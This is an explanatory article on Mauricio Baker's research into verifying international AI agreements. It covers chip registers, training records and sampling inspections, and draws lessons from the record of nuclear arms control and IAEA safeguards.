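# Mauricio Baker on verifying international AI agreements: lessons from nuclear arms control

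## Who Mauricio Baker is and why Baker thinks AI agreements need verification

Mauricio Baker is an AI policy researcher at RAND, a US research organisation, and a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. Baker studies how the parties to an international agreement on artificial intelligence could verify that the others follow its rules. Most of this research is in two works. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker asked whether checking AI rules poses problems that states already managed with nuclear weapons. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check how a state or company uses large numbers of AI chips, the high-end processors on which developers train and run AI models.

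### Career and works

Baker has a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Baker is an affiliate, Baker then worked under contract with OpenAI's Policy Research team, spent two years at RAND, and went on to the doctorate in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Baker did most of the research for the 2023 paper under the OpenAI contract, and notes in the paper that its views are not necessarily the company's.

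Baker also mentors in MATS, a research programme in which fellows work on AI safety and governance projects under established researchers. Baker's projects in an earlier round covered treaty verification, the funding of safety research and ways to track job losses from AI. The current projects, which Baker runs with Anjay Friedman of RAND, are all about verification.

One project idea from the earlier round was to model how a chip's power use relates to the work it does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham took up a closely related question in two 2026 papers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, they found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation an operator could hide. Their findings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* were more encouraging. A power meter outside the operator's control can detect synchronous training, in which many chips work in step on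 one model, and hiding from the meter takes a lot of resources.

Happenstance, a machine-generated online profile, also credits Baker with contributing to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), though it is a weaker source than those for Baker's other work. The second paper covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimates that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment.

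The field was tiny when the 2023 paper appeared. *AI governance needs technical work*, a BlueDot Impact overview signed by the AI Safety Fundamentals team, first guessed that 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing technical governance work on large-scale AI risks, then raised the guess to between 18 and 25 in April 2023. This work includes developing devices that count a chip's computations and methods for finding hidden data centres by their heat. Newcomers could study AI governance more broadly through the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. *AI Governance Course*, the post that launched the programme in late 2021, described an eleven-week online course with eight weeks of readings, group discussions and a four-week project. The Centre for Effective Altruism later recommended the curriculum as preparation for research or policy careers. Baker's Oxford and MATS biographies do not mention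 any role in the overview or the curriculum, or a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### What verification involves

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and technical mechanisms that check and enforce compliance. Baker works mainly on checking compliance.

Verification means finding out whether a party follows the rules. Enforcement comes next and means stopping or penalising a violator. Nuclear arms control splits the two between different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and states then have to act. Some tools could do both, such as a chip that blocks forbidden work. A verifier doesn't need to catch the violation itself, because if a party blocks the checks, the others can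 treat that as a sign of guilt.

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover, which can be a company or a government, must show that it complies with the rules, and a government body or a third party such as an international agency checks this as the Verifier. Two rival states that accept the same rules would each be both Prover and Verifier.

Checking starts from a declaration, in which the Prover reports what it holds and does. In the 2025 scheme, organisations with large clusters of AI chips would declare the clusters and what they used them for, down to the training data, the code and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the scheme relies on technology that can run agreed tests on the material and release little beyond the result. The Verifier has to establish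 that the declaration is true and complete. Baker pointed out in 2023 that even a false declaration helps, because it commits a cheating state to detailed lies, which are easier to disprove.

A rule might require developers to test every new frontier model for how much it could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The Verifier could rerun the test on a declared model, but that would achieve little if the developer had secretly trained a second, more dangerous one. The Verifier therefore needs a way to know that it has seen every large model that exists.

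The rules concern models, data and code, but Baker proposes checking compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Algorithms and data also drive AI progress, but they take up very little physical space and are hard to track. Electricity is easy to meter but has many other uses. Large-scale AI work, which the 2025 paper defines as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, needs specialised equipment from a highly concentrated supply chain. If a Verifier can account for all large-scale use of those chips, it can rule out a large secret model without searching ordinary computers.

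That choice leaves a gap. Baker and colleagues accept that a powerful model might do harm without large-scale deployment, and most of their methods would not reliably catch small-scale use. The threshold also becomes outdated as chips get faster and more plentiful and better algorithms get more out of each one, so the same capability needs less hardware every year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent a given capability indefinitely, but states can use it to oversee the newest systems while they prepare defences against capabilities that will later spread.

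### The argument from one-sided restraint

Baker's case for verification starts from risks that cross borders. The 2025 paper uses the hypothetical example of an insecurely developed AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one state takes precautions and its rival does not, the careful state weakens its own AI industry and still faces the danger from the rival's systems. Taking precautions makes sense for that state only if its rival takes them too.

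A promise from the rival offers little assurance, because the rival faces the same temptation. Examining the AI products that the rival sells would not be enough either, since a state could run a large disinformation operation or unsafe research without any public product. So rivals may restrain themselves only if they can check each other's compliance.

Baker and colleagues think this fear is already affecting policy. In the US Congress, technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would give China the lead. The Chinese government has backed away from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop is the greater threat. This evidence is only suggestive, because politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons would also cite foreign competition, and the episodes do not show whether either government would have accepted limits that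 it could verify.

In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Baker explains that weak verification undermines an agreement because parties have less to fear if they cheat, have more reason to cheat before someone else does, and are less likely to stop others from cheating. Baker assumes that states can tell when a verification system is weak. Baker also assumes that without good checks they face either a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, or a low-trust "assurance game", in which each would rather comply if it could count on the other to comply.

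A small example shows how detection changes the choice. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Baker's. Two states agree to restrain their AI development. If both comply, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A state that cheats undetected gets 4. A state whose cheating comes to light gets 1, because its rival then races as well. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating on a compliant rival is worth on average

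4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Compliance is worth 3, so cheating is worth less than complying once *p*, the chance of detection, exceeds one third. A cheater can expect 3.4 if the chance of detection is 20%, but only 2.5 if it is 50%. With these values, verification can miss violations fairly often and still deter them.

All of this assumes that the rival responds promptly. If it reacts slowly and the exposed cheater keeps part of its lead, detected cheating might be worth 2 instead of 1, and the chance of detection must then exceed one half. If it is worth 3, even certain detection leaves the cheater no worse off than a state that complied. This matters for AI because a lead of a few months could be an important advantage, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes. Baker wrote in 2023 that states must catch defectors quickly as well as reliably.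 The 2025 paper lists possible responses, from matching the violation to sanctions, export controls and even cyber or military attacks. The hope is that the threat alone would be enough.

Trust still matters. If a state in the example gets 0 for complying while its rival cheats undetected, then a state that is sure its rival will race does best to race too, unless the checks are perfect. Better checks reduce the confidence a state needs in its rival. At a 50% chance of detection, a state does better to comply only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply. At 90%, it does better to comply even if it gives its rival only about a 6% chance of complying.

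### Is verification the bottleneck between the United States and China?

Some advocates go further and treat verification as what the two leading AI powers need to reach a deal. Amodo makes this case in the title of *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, though it builds hardware for verification research and so has an interest in the answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development, and made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) were more guarded in *Verification for International AI Governance*, writing that the political feasibility of an agreement "can hinge on" whether the parties can verify it.

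In the 2023 paper, Baker writes that verification may be "a particularly thorny issue" but is far from the only one. Baker notes that negotiations could also fail for reasons such as international tensions, partisan obstruction, lobbying against regulation, technology that moves faster than diplomats, and a lack of political will at high levels of government. Even perfect inspection equipment would not solve most of these problems. Baker adds that some rules may be undesirable in any case because of their economic or military drawbacks.

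In the 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues give verification more weight, but still write only that it "could be crucial". They think a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of danger might create the political will for rivals to cooperate, much as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Even then, they write, states might cooperate only if they can verify compliance.

Recent joint work by Chinese and Western researchers fits that reading. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that verification "could expand the scope for cooperation". They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They do not say in the abstract which obstacle binds first. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that workable arrangements will need more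 research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

Official US-China talks on AI began with little prior agreement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) identified only one earlier agreement, from November 2024, on AI in nuclear command and control. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new government dialogue on AI. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but the US had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested a modest agenda, such as sharing limited information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The Center for American Progress hoped for more from a meeting planned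 for September, including a joint statement by the two presidents.

None of these proposals would need inspectors in data centres. That suggests political will is the tighter constraint at the moment, since the two governments have not yet agreed on a rule that would need verifying. An ambitious agreement would soon run into the technical problem as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governance requires. Building them jointly could be risky, as RAND warns that technical cooperation with China could pass on know-how. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful about the finished tools, saying they could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

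Each of the two obstacles also makes the other worse. A government that sees no way to verify its rival's compliance has less reason to work toward a treaty, and without that political effort few people will pay for verification equipment. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that Washington use the new dialogue with Beijing to draft guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures at the same time.

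## How nuclear agreements were checked, and how well it worked

States have verified compliance with more than a dozen nuclear treaties and other agreements over more than fifty years. Serious negotiations began after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their missiles, bombers and warheads in a series of bilateral treaties. Other treaties banned nuclear tests. Baker's 2023 paper examines how states checked each kind of agreement and how often they missed violations.

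### Counting uranium and plutonium

Getting nuclear material is the hardest step in making a bomb, so the IAEA concentrates on tracking uranium and plutonium. Both are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track than most goods. Tracking them is still difficult because nuclear power involves both. Reactor fuel is typically enriched uranium, and reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. An operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapons material instead.

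Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each one, and inspectors check the accounts. Most of their methods are simple, such as counting containers, weighing them, testing them with radiation detectors and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure it again if no one has. Inspectors also compare buildings with the floor plans the state submitted, to look for hidden rooms. They usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how fast the state could turn the material into a weapon, and they add some visits at random times.

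A cheating state could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors guard against large thefts with quick, rough measurements of many containers, and against small ones with precise measurements of a random sample. An invented example shows why a sample is enough. If someone has taken material from one in ten containers in a large store, and inspectors precisely measure *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one theft is

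1 − 0.9^*n*.

Inspectors need 22 measurements for a 90% chance of detection, 29 for 95% and 44 for 99%. To be certain, they would have to measure nearly the whole store. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance for the most sensitive material.

That goal applies to thefts large enough for one weapon, which the IAEA puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics argue that a bomb could require only half or even an eighth of that. If they are right, a state could take enough for a weapon without crossing the threshold. The IAEA's verification budget for the whole world was about $150 million in 2022.

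### Counting missiles and warheads

The Soviet Union refused inspections in the first arms limitation talks because it feared espionage. Under the SALT I agreements of 1972, each side therefore relied on its own satellites and other remote monitoring tools, known as "national technical means", and agreed not to interfere with the other side's tools.

Inspections began with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that grew out of the 1980s negotiations. Co-author Nikolai Sokov took part in the INF and START I talks on the Soviet side. The parties tracked each missile from the day it entered the count until its destruction. They regularly exchanged data on where their missiles were and checked it by visiting some of the sites at short notice.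 Because the data covered each base separately, a visit to one base could expose a false declaration.

The two sides also watched three missile assembly plants on each other's territory. Teams of 30 monitors lived nearby and guarded the perimeter without going in. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few exits, where the monitors could measure or X-ray it.

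START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons and had a 74-page inspection protocol. New START followed in 2010, with simpler procedures and a cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was the first treaty to let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Before the pandemic, the two sides made eighteen visits a year, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

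Verification did not get stricter with every treaty. The 2002 agreement SORT had no verification measures of its own and relied on START I's while that treaty lasted. US intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance without START I, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain.

### Listening for nuclear tests

Sensors can pick up a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so checking a test ban requires far less access to other countries' territory. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory.

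The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, but it has not entered into force because several of the states that must ratify it have not. Its International Monitoring System operates anyway, with about 300 stations that detect ground tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion much as they would an earthquake, and they trace particles to their source by running a wind model in reverse. The network has detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Until the treaty enters into force, nobody can use its inspection rights to settle an ambiguous signal.

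### How inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Under Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements, inspectors checked the sites a state declared and had little power to look anywhere else. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to facilities the IAEA was inspecting, and came close to making a bomb. Other governments learned how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that safeguards failed to reveal while under these agreements.

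Baker found four explanations in the literature for why the negotiators had left the gap, though the experts who offer them cite little evidence:

- Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them.
- They thought that most states could not build the whole chain of nuclear plants on their own.
- Governments would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere.
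- The IAEA had no good method for finding hidden sites.

The first assumption was wrong, as Iraq showed. Baker thinks the others were true at the time but did not stay true for long, and that the agreements were too rigid to adapt. They allowed "special inspections" of suspicious places, but in practice the IAEA could ask for one only if it already had credible evidence of a violation.

After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles of nuclear material. In 1997 its board approved a model for a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts this protocol must also report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and inspectors can ask to visit almost any location in the country. Each state has to ratify its own protocol, so adoption took years. By 2023 more than half of the NPT's non-nuclear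 members had adopted one, but many had not. The IAEA does not claim that a state without a protocol is free of secret facilities.

Inspectors who can go almost anywhere still need to know where to look. When Baker wrote, the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the Security Council after the war. Its ordinary procedures didn't provide the main lead in any of the four cases. This is a small sample, and almost all the cases involved states without an Additional Protocol in force. But Baker found no expert who disputed that the tips were irreplaceable. The reason is that intelligence agencies can use spies, intercept communications and watch trade in nuclear equipment, and they have better satellite images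 than the IAEA.

Intelligence agencies' tips to the IAEA are voluntary and may come late. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Tips also cannot replace inspectors, since an accused government can dismiss a foreign agency's claims as disinformation. Baker suggests that an IAEA investigation gives the accusation international credibility.

### What governments would accept

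The early agreements left out some inspection powers partly because governments bargained over them. Governments wanted inspections that worked, but also wanted to protect their secrets, keep costs down and preserve their sovereignty. In the IAEA's early years, they would have regarded short-notice visits, which are now routine, as a violation of sovereignty.

Secrecy was a problem even between states that wanted a treaty. Exact data on missile locations helps an inspector, but as Mayhew and colleagues point out, it also helps the other side aim at the missiles. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count the shapes underneath without seeing the design. Other precautions included escorts for inspectors, checks on their equipment and cameras that did not transmit live pictures.

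Verification required money for inspections and disrupted military bases and factories. Mayhew and colleagues name this burden as the main reason the United States and Russia replaced START I in 2009–2010 instead of extending it.

Baker found several other pressures in the records:

- **Commercial advantage.** Non-nuclear states feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. To reassure them, nuclear-weapon states offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants.
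- **Military safety.** Either side could suspend almost all START I verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis.
- **Law and privacy.** States objected to proposals that would have required new legislation or given inspectors unconditional access to private places.
- **Domestic politics.** New START included an exchange of missile flight-test data that its chief US negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought unnecessary for verification. Some senators had insisted on it.

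### How much the record proves

Baker concludes that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of agreement has had no known major failure. For non-proliferation, that system is safeguards with an Additional Protocol; for arms limits, the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START; and for test bans, the International Monitoring System.

The finding is accurate, but it rests on very few attempts. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol. Inspectors sampled three suspected sites there and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain, though it was unclear how long after the activity they found them. A system that detects half of all violations would have an even chance of a perfect record after one attempt. States that plan to cheat can also avoid the strongest system by not adopting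 an Additional Protocol.

The test-ban network has more evidence in its favour. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. If it had only a 60% chance of detecting each test, independently of the others, it would have caught all six less than 5% of the time. But North Korea announced its tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a small explosion that a state tried to hide.

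Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility, although seven states pursued weapons while they were NPT members. The most advanced of these programmes relied on secret facilities instead. This suggests that safeguards deter states from diverting material from declared sites, even if they pushed some of the cheating elsewhere.

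Nuclear weapons programs that stayed secret would not appear in any of these records. Baker argues that there are probably few, because a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has reason to reveal it, and new governments sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. However, Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons.

The only accusation of serious secret cheating under the three inspection treaties concerned the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile, but only about five years after development had begun. Baker tentatively judges US monitoring adequate. The missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing, which took another two years to finish. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of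 the Soviet Union's intermediate-range force before the treaty. A five-year delay would be much harder to accept in AI, where a lead of months may matter.

Detecting a violation did not prevent the treaty's collapse in 2019. Russia made accusations of its own, and the commission that handled compliance disputes could not resolve them. Mayhew and colleagues think that the parties should have used the commission more, and that such disputes are best raised early and in private, before governments commit themselves in public.

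### New START and Iran in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors have since lost much or all of their access under two of the systems in Baker's study. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023, and in September 2025 it offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The United States had not replied when New START expired on 5 February 2026, Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The United States wants a new treaty. Russia has said it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does, according to Wolf (2026) in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*. The Russian offer includes no verification.

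Even before the treaty expired, the lack of inspections left doubt about compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that deployed warheads may have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, which inspectors might have confirmed or ruled out if they had been able to count warheads.

Losing access has been more dangerous in Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what happened. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.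 A September deal to resume inspections lasted until November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

By 19 November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The IAEA does not know where this uranium is now.

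The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In 2021, Iran had stopped following a rule that requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older rule, states normally report a facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material is due to arrive.

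Russia and Iran both ended inspectors' access openly, so neither case is a secret violation that got past a working system. The IAEA board's finding against Iran came before the war. It concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had investigated for years, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Baker's finding about detection therefore still holds, but only while states let inspectors in. Once inspectors leave, the IAEA's information becomes outdated, and the agency can no longer tell whether anyone has moved the uranium it once measured.

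The case also weakens the idea that refusing checks can be taken as a sign of guilt. Iran says the attacks and continuing threats make normal inspections impossible. The European Union rejects this in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), saying there is no technical reason for inspectors to stay away. Even so, the bombing gives Iran an explanation for its refusal other than having something to hide.

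Other states were slow to act on the finding. According to the UK government (2026), the board put off reporting it to the Security Council in June and September 2025 to give Iran time to change course. The board voted to report it only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, with Russia and China voting against. Two months later, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

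Remote monitoring has lasted better because it does not need the monitored country's permission. The test-ban network still operates, and the IAEA has used commercial satellite images to spot regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. But the images cannot show how much uranium is still inside.

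## Baker's 2023 argument: from counting uranium to counting AI chips

Drawing on the nuclear record, Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would mostly be ones that states have already managed. By "managed", Baker means that some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty, states adopted it anyway, and it went on to have a strong record. The argument covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, and it assumes that those chips contain mechanisms that help a Verifier find out what work they did.

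### Shavit's scheme for recording AI training

For an example of such mechanisms, Baker points to work that Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University published at about the same time. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a Verifier could check a training run after the fact:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of them and stores it where the owner cannot change it.
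2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The Verifier tests whether that record would really have produced the weights behind the fingerprint.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of all AI chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.

If a developer hides a training run, the run's fingerprints will match no record, and a made-up record should fail the test. Inspectors still need to examine chips in person, because a state with unlimited access to its own chips can probably defeat their electronic protections, though most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide.

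Some problems were still unsolved in 2023. Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit only outlines how to keep the register of chips, while Baker works out that part in detail.

### Three obstacles and two preparations

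Baker asks which of the pressures that shaped nuclear negotiations would cause trouble for chip-based verification. Some look minor because, for example, inspectors could respect privacy by visiting data centres rather than homes, and treaty members could protect their industries with joint export controls. Baker expects serious trouble from secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers.

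Companies and governments may fear that inspections, or the mechanisms in the chips, would expose their data and software to spies. They may not even want to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States also let inspectors work close to secret centrifuge, missile and warhead designs, under strict precautions.

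Verification would also cost money. Manufacturers would have to build the mechanisms into chips, the mechanisms would use computing time, and inspections would interrupt data centres. Baker estimates that inspections would cost about the same as the IAEA's or less. Keeping the other costs down would take research and narrow rules.

Governments also lack laws and experience to build on for verifying AI agreements. Nuclear verification started small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and during the 1960s they expanded to all the declared facilities in a state, decades before the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's flexible powers made this easier, because it could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, without the separate ratifications that slowed the protocol.

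Baker therefore recommends that researchers develop secure, affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends that governments set up an early, incomplete verification system with flexible powers, so they can quickly close its gaps when the political will arises.

The nuclear record is good evidence for starting small, but it cannot show that anyone will find a safe way to inspect AI chips. With such a method, secrecy would almost by definition no longer be a serious objection, so much of the difficulty lies in research that Baker assumes will succeed. Baker admits that the two preparations are "tall orders".

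### A register of every AI chip

An appendix to the 2023 paper describes how chip accounting could work. Under Baker's hypothetical treaty, every cutting-edge AI chip has a unique identifier. States report each chip's identifier, specifications and location to an international organisation, and also report the machines that make chips. Data-centre-quality chips are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them.

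A state that wants a secret stock must either make chips secretly or take them from the declared stock. Baker goes through the ways to do this and the checks that could reveal each one:

| How a state might cheat | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Under-report a factory's output | Instruments on the chip-making machines, purchase records, monitors at the factory exits |
| Run undeclared machines in a declared factory | Inspections, comparison with floor plans, purchase records, monitors at the exits |
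| Build a secret factory | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Remove chips from a data centre or storage site | Random checks of listed chips, cameras |
| Remove chips in transit | Cameras and GPS devices on the journey, random checks at declared sites |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction, or a compulsory wait until the chips are obsolete |

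If these checks miss some chips, inspectors might still find them where the state uses them. Satellite images and purchases of data-centre equipment could point to a secret data centre. A state might instead hide extra chips inside a declared data centre, so inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, check some of their identifiers, look for hidden rooms and watch the exits in case staff move chips during the visit.

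Someone could also tamper with a chip and leave it in its proper place. To catch this, inspectors would examine a random sample of listed chips, and cameras would monitor the hardware for tampering. Many inspections would happen at random times and on short notice.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips: two or more checks on every way of obtaining them, two or more on every way of keeping and using them, and human sources such as informants. Inspections, cameras and human sources provide three layers against altered chips. Baker tentatively considers the system highly reliable, partly because some layers seem capable of a 90% chance of detection on their own.

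However, the layers could fail together, because inspections, cameras and exit monitors all need the host state's cooperation. A state that withdrew it, as Iran did in 2025, would disable most of them. Baker also says the design is not a policy suggestion. It favours methods with nuclear precedents because their political feasibility is easier to judge, which Baker considers too little basis for a recommendation.

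### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors could sample chips much as the IAEA samples containers of nuclear material. Take an invented case, not one of Baker's, in which a state lists a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%. Inspectors pick *n* identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Their chance of picking at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

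which reaches 90% at about 230 chips. If the state lists 10 million chips and has moved the same 10,000, only 0.1% are missing, and inspectors have to check about 2,300.

In both cases they check about 0.023% of the stock. That share depends on how many missing chips count as a serious violation. If the threshold were 1,000, inspectors would have to check ten times as many chips. The method also only detects listed chips that are missing. Inspectors can't sample a chip that was never listed, so monitoring the factories matters at least as much as visiting data centres.

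In the last appendix, Baker compares the burden of such inspections with that of the IAEA's in three ways:

- **Visits.** The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates put the number of large data centres at 100 to 1,000, and presumably far fewer have cutting-edge AI chips. The leading chipmakers each report fewer than 20 modern factories.
- **Items checked.** The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and, by Baker's estimate, 140,000 other items a year. For AI, Baker assumes a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, in which a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. A 90% chance of detection then requires 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year.
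- **Lost output.** Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4% of world output. If each plant loses two days a year to inspections, the cost is 0.002% of world output. For AI, Baker assumes that every check puts 100 chips out of use for a day and, to be cautious, that AI chips produce everything in the world economy. The cost is then 0.006%.

Baker warns against treating these rough calculations as robust predictions. They assume monitors can measure a factory's output without stopping production, and costs could be much higher if they can't. Inspectors would also have to make more checks as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

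Shavit reached a similar result with a different method. With 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

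Hiring them might be difficult. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Judging a training record might require such engineers, though checking serial numbers doesn't.

### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

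Baker concedes that verifying limits on AI differs from nuclear verification in several ways. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find, but AI chips leave no radioactive trace. Inspectors can also analyze nuclear material to detect false claims about past activity. In its first inspections in North Korea, for example, the IAEA found that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. A swab from an empty warehouse would not show how many chips it once held. Nuclear inspectors also never had to verify software or work out what a computer had done. And governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after seeing what the weapons could do, whereas in 2023 they gave AI security a fairly low priority, which makes costly checks harder to accept.

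The supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, which is an advantage for verifying AI agreements. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, using machines from a single supplier, ASML. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes how much this helps, because Chinese companies may eventually catch up and better algorithms can partly replace chips. It describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

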